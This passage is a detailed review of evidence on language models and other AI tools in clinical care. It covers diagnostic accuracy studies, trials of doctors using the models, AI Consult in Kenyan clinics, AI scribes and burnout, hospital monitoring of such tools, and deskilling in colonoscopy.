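INTERNIST-1's builders left out more than half of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases they considered, because the program did not cover all the diseases involved. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, were able to give o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, all 143 diagnostic cases that the journal had published since 2021. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. The model might have seen some of the cases in training, but it did only slightly worse on those published after its training ended (74%) than on earlier ones (80%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

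On 70 of the cases, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis or something very close to it 89% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Models have kept improving since, so scores from those years are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A published case gives a model every important fact at once, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works step by step, as a doctor does. It uses one language model to play five doctors, according to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper tests and one checks the work. In one case, a patient had fallen repeatedly and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on a nerve disorder and never found the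 cause. MAI-DxO identified scurvy as a possibility because the patient had had stomach surgery and ate little fruit, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

On 304 of the journal's cases, MAI-DxO made the correct diagnosis about 83% of the time, compared with about 36% for doctors who could look things up. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the doctors as general physicians. In practice, they would refer many such patients to a specialist, so the gap exaggerates what a hospital would gain. The journal also chooses cases because they are unusual, and a program that is good at diagnosing rare diseases could still order too many tests for common ones.

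*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) used 150 primary care cases, which are closer to everyday work. Doctorina, a specialised system, chose the reference diagnosis in 82% of cases, and physicians in 57%. Four general-purpose models scored between 67% and 79%, and the best of them, Kimi, was not clearly worse than Doctorina. When the alternative diagnoses in the reference answer also counted as correct, Doctorina scored 97% and the physicians 85%. About half of the original gap therefore came from physicians choosing a reasonable alternative.

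All of these studies test only the first step, whether the program is right.

### Second opinions from emergency records

Brodeur and colleagues also tested a later version of the model, o1, on the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two senior doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit, using what the record contained by then. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing their source. The table shows how often the model's lists and each doctor's lists included the correct diagnosis or something very close.

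| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The records were ordinary hospital notes, unedited for the test. Adam Rodman, one of the investigators, told NPR that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The model's lead was largest at triage, when doctors know least about the patient. This contrasts encouragingly with QMR, which did far worse when its users had only the early information.

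The sample was small. At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better doctor about 42, and by admission the lead had shrunk to two patients. The doctors were giving second opinions, so the study does not show that o1 would have beaten the treating doctors. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where to send the patient. A better list of diagnoses may not change those decisions. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss.

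The investigators titled their 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They dropped "superhuman" from the title of the published version, in which they call for trials in real care.

### The trial in which access barely helped

If a model is more accurate than doctors, giving doctors the model should make them more accurate. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in late 2023 with 50 American doctors and six of the 105 cases that Berner's group had written to test QMR and its competitors. Nobody had published those cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned them. All the doctors could use their usual sources, such as medical websites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

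The typical score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

The trial tests whether doctors turn a model's good advice into better decisions on paper. It does not test whether they would choose to consult the model, because every doctor with a surviving transcript had done so. The loss therefore occurred after doctors read the model's answers and before they wrote down their own. Friedman and colleagues had found a similarly modest gain from QMR and Iliad in 1999, but those programs were often wrong.

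### Why the doctors did worse than the model

Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors did not know how to use GPT-4 effectively. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave the model each whole case, while the doctors could type whatever they liked. More than half of the doctors had never used such a model or had used one less than once a month. Those who used one more often scored five points higher with GPT-4 than without it, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero.

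Another possibility is anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first idea when new evidence should change it. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis may use the model to look up details, or dismiss an answer that disagrees. Distrust would produce the same result, because the doctor would discount whatever the model suggested. The trial tested none of these explanations, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence, points out.

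The scoring may also have suited the model. Doctors had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each one, choose a final diagnosis and suggest next steps. By the published scoring rules, a perfect answer earned 19 points:

3 for the diagnoses + 12 for the findings + 2 for the final diagnosis + 2 for the next steps = 19

Almost two thirds of the points were for writing down evidence, which a language model does instantly and thoroughly. A doctor with an hour for six cases might know the evidence but not write it all out. The model scored 18 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, or about three and a half points per case, and the scores do not show how much of that lead reflects better judgement. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of an at least partly correct answer were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, although this too could be due to chance (95%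 confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). The trial may therefore have missed a useful benefit.

### Trials with other tasks, training and a new design

In a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Again, half of them could use GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a third trial, with 70 clinicians. Its investigators designed it in response to the first trial and instructed GPT-4 to give its own opinion, compare it with the clinician's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Some clinicians saw the model's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

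| Task and design | Usual sources only | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary chat | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, ordinary chat | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnosis, redesigned chat | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (clinician first) | 90% |

On management decisions, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. General distrust of the model or bad prompting does not easily explain the difference from the diagnosis trial, since doctors in both trials used the same model in the same kind of window. Anchoring fits better, because a doctor may be less committed to a first answer when a case has several acceptable treatments. However, the two trials used different doctors, cases and scoring.

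The redesigned chat recovered much of the benefit that the ordinary one had lost. It shows the model's assessment and where that differs from the doctor's, so the doctor does not have to think of the right question. In terms of the formula in the first section, the redesign raised the share of good advice that doctors followed.

Training may help too. In Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave doctors 20 hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned them to work on written cases with or without GPT-4o. Those with the model scored 71% and the others 43%. Because all the doctors were trained, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the training. These doctors also had more room to improve than the Americans in the first trial.

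### Combining a radiologist's judgement with a machine's

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested an image-reading program instead of a language model. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the program's probabilities, and with and without the patient's history. The program was more accurate than most of them. The history improved their readings, but on average the program's probabilities did not. Its confident predictions improved the readings, while its uncertain ones made them worse.

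The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with what the radiologists should have concluded by combining their own opinion with the program's. The radiologists gave the program's opinion too little weight compared with their own and wrongly treated the two opinions as independent.

The second error resembles the double counting in the Leeds program. Suppose a disease has a 50% probability, and a radiologist sees a shadow that raises the odds to 4 to 1. The program also gives odds of 4 to 1, based on the same shadow. If neither used any other evidence, the odds are still 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A radiologist who treats the program's result as independent evidence multiplies the two odds and gets 16 to 1, or 94%.

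Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training or better design can correct these errors, most cases are best given to either the program or a radiologist, not both. That conclusion depends on the program and the task. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists who could see the software's scores found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

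Doctors have less reason to check a model as it improves. Qazi's group ran another trial to measure automation bias in 44 doctors who had taken the same kind of training. All could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Doctors given the faulty set scored 73%, while those given sound recommendations scored 85%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

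If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. But no good model is wrong half of the time. If one case in ten had faulty advice, the average loss would be about 3 points, far less than doctors gained from the model in the group's other trial. A doctor who would have been right alone may still harm a patient by following the model, an important risk that the average hides. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also reports both better average accuracy and misplaced trust.

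Errors can also pass from the doctor to the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models on 61 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, first without a clinician's view and then with one that was either expert or deliberately misleading. The models followed both the expert and the misleading views. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may therefore have a wrong diagnosis confirmed with better arguments than their own. Asking for the model's opinion first avoids this, but makes it easier for the model to influence the doctor.

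### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) asks patients about their symptoms in a text chat, chooses each question based on its current list of possible diagnoses, and ends by suggesting possible causes. Google had previously tested it with actors playing patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried it with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit, and the clinic's staff sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor or nurse practitioner.

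A doctor watched every chat and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, or if AMIE might cause harm. No doctor had to stop a chat, but with only 100 chats, the true rate at which chats need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The doctors did step in with comments, once to correct AMIE for treating a past operation as a future one. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), they corrected or added to as many as six chats.

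Two of the 100 patients did not attend their appointments. For the other 98, a panel of doctors worked out the final diagnosis from the records eight weeks later. That diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and was its first suggestion in 56%. Other doctors, who did not know the source, rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but preferred the clinicians' plans on cost and practicality.

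The 90% figure should be treated with some caution. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the panel had to rely on a clinician's opinion. In most cases the treating clinician had been able to read AMIE's suggestions first, so AMIE may have influenced the answer it was marked against. The patients were also easier than average to help by chat, because the study excluded emergencies, mental health problems and anyone without a computer. Even so, AMIE matched clinicians who could examine the patients, which is impressive given that it could not.

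The study also tested whether clinicians would see and use the information. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they had not had a chance to read it. The chat did not run inside the clinic's record system, and staff had to email each transcript. Some clinicians disliked reviewing the same patient twice. In 57% of the cases where clinicians had read the information, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether those changes were for the better.

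Randomised trials of similar tools have measured how well the visit goes. Brodeur and colleagues cite one in which patients gave a language model their history before seeing a specialist. Doing so made consultations more efficient and improved the perceived coordination of care. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*, reports that patients who received a plain-language summary beforehand rated their interactions with their surgeons more highly. Better consultations are valuable in themselves, but neither result shows that patients became healthier.

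### AI Consult in Nairobi

The largest studies of a language model in ordinary care come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. In 2019 and 2020, before it used a language model, Penda built simple rules and reminders for common conditions into its electronic record. It also made other efforts to improve quality, and within a year adherence to guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90%. But the rules covered only a few of the problems that clinicians saw.

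Penda's first language model tool, in early 2024, ran only when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o and checks the notes automatically as the clinician completes each part of the record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician may ignore. A red warning stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes the decision.

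The designers spent much of their effort on timing and avoiding alert fatigue. At first they planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave red warnings for missing details that clinicians at Penda rarely had time to collect. The designers fixed this by rewriting the prompt to include examples of when to use each colour.

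From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the investigators compared 39,849 visits. In the first month, a red warning remained unresolved at the end of 35% to 40% of these clinicians' visits, about the same as among clinicians for whom the program ran invisibly. The investigators then watched clinicians at work, found that the program had become too slow when many people used it at once, and cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also appointed an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to coach the others and showed clinicians how their use of the warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% among clinicians using AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the other group.

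Doctors who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult rated the notes from a random sample of visits. The table shows the reduction in errors before and after the push to increase use of AI Consult.

| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The reductions in the main period imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The model was the same throughout, so the larger effect on diagnosis and treatment probably came from the faster program and the coaching, although clinicians also had more practice by then. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings, as the share of visits in which the program's first check was red fell from 45% to 35%.

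The main weakness is that the raters saw only the notes. A clinician can clear a red warning by writing a fuller note, and raters may mistake this for better care. Penda called patients eight days later but reached fewer than 40% of them. Of those reached, 3.8% in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyse it.

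### A randomised trial that measured patients' health

A team led by researchers outside OpenAI then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. This outcome depends on every step from having access to the program to the patient's recovery.

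Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI Consult patients and 9% of the others. The investigators estimated that the program's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

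The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a smaller one that would still be worthwhile. Failure was rarer than the investigators had expected because most patients recover from the ordinary infections seen in clinics. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more if patients of the same clinician have similar results. The investigators considered extending the trial to look at deaths and hospital admissions, but this would have required more than 100,000 patients.

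The notes improved, as they had in the earlier study. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But the investigators found no improvement in several tasks, including giving antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever and treating high blood pressure. The University of Birmingham's title, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is therefore fair only if better notes reflect better decisions.

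Inaccurate advice does not seem to have been the main obstacle. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' responses were unjustified. Unlike the main period of the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the program, because the investigators wanted to know its effect in routine care.

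Clinicians with and without the program worked side by side, so they may also have learned from one another. The earlier rollout had ended only four days before the trial began, and anyone who had learned from the program's warnings and then joined the control group would have made the program look less useful. Penda's clinics were also better run than many others in Kenya, which left less to improve.

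Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. A clinician named Njeri told NPR that AI Consult had led her to refer a child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. She called it "something I would have missed on any other day" (Michigan Public, 2026). One story cannot show how often this happens, but a child with a slowly developing illness might have counted as a treatment success with or without the referral.

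The model added about 4 cents to the cost per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The typical consultation took 11 minutes with or without the model.

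## Language models in daily practice and who checks them, 2024 to 2026

Penda's clinicians used AI Consult partly because it ran inside the record they already filled in. In the United States, language models have mostly entered practice through tools for other jobs, such as writing notes and looking up research. Hundreds of thousands of American clinicians now use such a tool every month. There is much less evidence on how often these tools change what clinicians do for patients.

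### What doctors use the models for

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* collected answers from 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026. Its summary says that more than 80% of doctors use AI professionally, but in the detailed results 72% had at least one use for AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. Another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

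| Use in the doctor's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting visits, charts or billing codes | 21% | 28% |
| Summarising a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Helping with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Doctors chose whether to take part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The answers also don't show how often a doctor uses a tool.

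Usage logs are better evidence on that point. OpenEvidence is a service that answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a Swiss site about medical AI, summarises a study of the service's logs that *JAMA* published in October 2026. More than 950,000 American clinicians asked the service 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to more than 703,000, and 90% of users returned the following month.

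Of the questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis, which is still about 38 million questions. The 17% in the survey may therefore understate how many doctors get diagnostic help from a language model, since a doctor who asks OpenEvidence what could cause a symptom might describe this as summarising research.

The study did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses articles to the company. The high return rate is good evidence that clinicians find the answers useful, but a doctor who opens the tool to confirm an existing plan may save time or worry without changing a decision. Most published tests of these models concern diagnosis or exam questions, so researchers know less about the accuracy of treatment advice, which is what clinicians ask for most often.

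In December 2026 the company offered to connect OpenEvidence to any electronic record without licence or integration fees, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). With that connection, doctors would no longer have to leave the record and retype the facts, a step that was one of the main complaints about QMR.

### Time saved by note-writing tools

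An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note, which the clinician corrects and signs. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of simulated visits, clinicians spent 36.3% of the visit on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one.

Time savings in real clinics have been much smaller. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial in which investigators randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. Doctors given a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the usual-methods group. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less than that group, but the 1.7% difference could easily be due to chance.

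Much of the loss occurred because doctors often left the scribe off. They used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, and all notes normally take about the same time, the saving per visit was

9.5% / 0.295 = 32%

This is close to what a human scribe can achieve. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of human scribes in two emergency departments, in which documentation time fell by 36%. However, doctors probably chose the visits where Nabla would help most, so using it for every visit might not triple the benefit.

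A larger but non-randomised study compared more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI scribes at five American institutions with 6,770 who did not. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% reduction, and saw one more patient every two weeks. Their time on records outside working hours did not fall. Only 32% of adopters used the scribe in more than half of their visits, and this group saved about three times as much documentation time.

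### The effect on burnout

Early reports that AI scribes reduced burnout were impressive but unreliable. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days, but the study had no comparison group. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) describes surveys at two large health systems, where only 22% of users at one and 11% at the other answered the final questionnaire. Clinicians who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply.

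Randomised trials give firmer support. In the 238-doctor trial, work exhaustion, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 points with DAX Copilot and 0.23 with Nabla, though the Nabla result could be due to chance. A trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, gave Abridge's scribe to 66 clinicians in three waves, in random order. The clinicians completed 99.7% of the surveys. According to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, the scribe reduced burnout and documentation time. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, put the time saved at about 20 minutes per eight-hour day.

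The UW Health clinicians had volunteered, and everyone in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, which could affect how they answered questions about their mood. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, found that, based on the results so far, a new clinic could see no benefit.

Rebecca Mishuris, who co-led the five-institution study, thinks the minutes saved are too few to explain the whole fall in burnout. Clinicians interviewed at UW Health said they could pay more attention to the patient and had less to keep in mind, so a scribe may also make the working day less tiring without shortening it much. None of these studies shows that patients became healthier.

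### Why notes came before diagnosis

An AI scribe saves doctors work they would otherwise have to do, as PUFF did when it drafted lung-test reports. Doctors don't need to recognise a case as hard before turning the scribe on. They can also judge the draft without believing that the program knows more medicine than they do, because they were in the room.

Hospitals have financial reasons to buy AI scribes. In the five-institution study, revenue rose by $167 a month for each clinician who adopted one. UW Health cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, and its spending on human scribes fell by $4.4 million. The net saving also depends on what the hospital pays for software and monitoring. A diagnostic program may benefit patients more, but its only financial effect on the hospital may be the cost of extra tests.

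Doctors also accept help with clinical questions, not only with paperwork. OpenEvidence gives clinical advice, and its use grew very fast. It resembles the toolkit that Miller and Masarie wanted QMR to be, since a doctor can ask one narrow question and get an answer quickly. Doctors were already looking things up, and OpenEvidence made that easier. Tools seem to spread when they save effort on clinical or administrative tasks that doctors already do.

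### Prescription renewals in Utah

In the earlier examples, a clinician reviews the output before anyone acts on it. But *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Utah became the first American state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. The company Doctronic runs the chatbot. State and federal laws do not allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the FDA signalled it would not intervene.

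Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than diagnosis because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But someone still has to notice when the patient should stop taking it. Some common blood pressure drugs can harm a fetus, for example, so a renewal that was safe in March may be dangerous in June if the patient has become pregnant.

When the pilot began in January 2026, Doctronic said that its treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This has the same weakness as the concordance studies of Watson for Oncology, and it tested a different task. Under the pilot's original terms, doctors would also review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Such a review should expose common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Even if the doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about

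3 / 250 = 1.2%

or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals.

By July 2026 Utah's medical board wanted the pilot halted. Supporters can reply that the present system fails patients too. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) describes the pilot's aim as easing severe shortages of clinicians, and a patient who cannot get a renewal in time may run out of a drug they need. A fair test would compare patients who use the chatbot with those who use the ordinary route, counting missed doses as well as unsafe renewals.

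### How a hospital can check a tool

A hospital that buys a model has to check whether it works there and keeps working. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published voluntary guidance on this. They advised hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, assess each tool for risk and bias, monitor its quality, train staff and report safety problems confidentially.

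When last surveyed, many hospitals were not testing their predictive models for accuracy or bias. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of American hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, mostly before they adopted language models.

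UW Health has documented its process for the Abridge scribe in unusual detail. Before the trial, its researchers and managers agreed who would approve the tool, who would handle problems and how they would judge success. They also connected the scribe to the electronic record and built a dashboard to track its use and accuracy.

For a program that raises alarms, the next step is a silent test, in which the program runs on current patients but staff cannot see the results. Mass General Brigham did this with Epic's second sepsis model. A silent test harms nobody, but it cannot show how staff will respond to the alarms, and it can take a long time. If 2% of patients have the condition, a hospital needs about 2,500 patients to see 50 cases. A scribe is harder to test silently because someone has to grade its prose against the recording or the clinician's own note.

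UW Health first tried its scribe with a small group of clinicians and found a serious problem. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that the accuracy of diagnosis coding in the notes fell from 79% to 35% after a change to the note template. This drop could have happened without any change to the scribe itself. Accuracy recovered when the team redesigned the template and trained the users.

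After the trial, UW Health extended the scribe to 556 clinicians, who use it for 64% of eligible notes. The health system aims to reach 800 clinicians. Releasing a tool in stages limits the harm from faults that the pilot missed. If the hospital chooses the order at random, as in the trial, it can also fairly compare clinicians who have the tool with those still waiting.

The hospital then has to watch for drift, a change in performance over time as patients, forms or software change. Afshar and Baumann note that the vendor can update the scribe without telling the hospital. Every two weeks their team compared changes among users with changes among other clinicians. Suppose daily time on notes rises from 60 to 70 minutes among users and from 75 to 80 minutes among the others. The change specific to users is

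(70 − 60) − (80 − 75) = 5 minutes

so a busier fortnight for everyone explains only half of the increase. A significant difference leads the team to look for a cause. This method stops working once every clinician has the tool, because nobody is left for comparison.

Time spent on notes is also weak evidence of whether the notes are right. UW Health therefore used a second language model to check diagnosis codes, after confirming that its scores closely matched those of professional coders. It also had a model grade 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.4 for accuracy on what appears to be a five-point scale. Using a model makes large audits practical, but it may overlook the same mistakes as the scribe, so people still need to check a sample.

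Finally, someone needs the authority to switch the tool off. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, when COVID-19 patients were setting off too many of them. Many other hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after the Michigan study.

### Colonoscopy without the computer

Switching a program off is safe only if staff can still do the work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some clinics use AI software that marks possible growths on the screen.

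Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

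The researchers suggest that doctors who grow used to the marks become less attentive without them. However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of procedures nearly doubled. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that tired or hurried doctors might also find fewer growths, and doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months.

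The results with the software switched on strengthen these doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, no more than before they had the software. Randomised trials suggest that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so something else may have lowered detection throughout the later period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the software's benefit because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for workload. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

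*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The study counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable between countries.

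| Doctors | Before the software | Software on | Software off, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss. Before adjustment for differences between patients, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after they stopped using the software (95% confidence interval, 24% lower to 12% higher). The comparable Polish estimate was 30% lower odds, so a loss of that size is unlikely in Norway. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop expecting help. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, so they may never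 have relied on it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue in a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the task, and that this shift is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software fails. They recommend regular practice without the software and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń's team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

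The evidence is too weak to show that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skills, and it is weaker still for trainees who have never worked without a language model. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of doctors were worried about skill loss among students and residents, and 28% about their own.

### Whether approval catches errors

Most hospitals rely on a clinician to approve each note or answer. A doctor checking a note heard the conversation, which helps, but may notice a false statement more easily than an omission. Participants in the trial of 238 doctors reported that the scribes made clinically significant mistakes "occasionally".

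An answer from OpenEvidence can be harder to check because 35% to 88% of the questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field. A reference also does not prove that the model has interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient, according to the editorial published with the study.

Careful checking also uses up the time the tool saves. For a doctor who sees 20 patients and saves 16 minutes a day, spending an extra 48 seconds checking each note would cancel the saving. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, including four with planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. The sample was small and the patients were imaginary, but the result gives little reason to treat a doctor's approval as a reliable safeguard.

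Clinicians may check less as a model improves, which can harm patients if the model later gets worse. In a hypothetical example, 5% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch 80% of these, so 1% of notes enter the record with a serious error. The model then improves until only 1% of drafts contain one, and clinicians relax and catch half. Now 0.5% of notes enter the record with a serious error, so patients are safer despite the weaker checking. But if an update pushes the model's error rate back to 5% and clinicians still catch half, the share rises to 2.5%, which is higher than at the start.

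Clinicians' approval is therefore least dependable when a tool that has been working well suddenly changes. This happened at UW Health, where coding accuracy fell by more than half after a template problem, even though clinicians were responsible for reviewing their notes. However, doctors may check billing codes less carefully than drug doses. The team could measure the fall because it was auditing the notes separately.

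## Liability and regulation, 1985 to 2026

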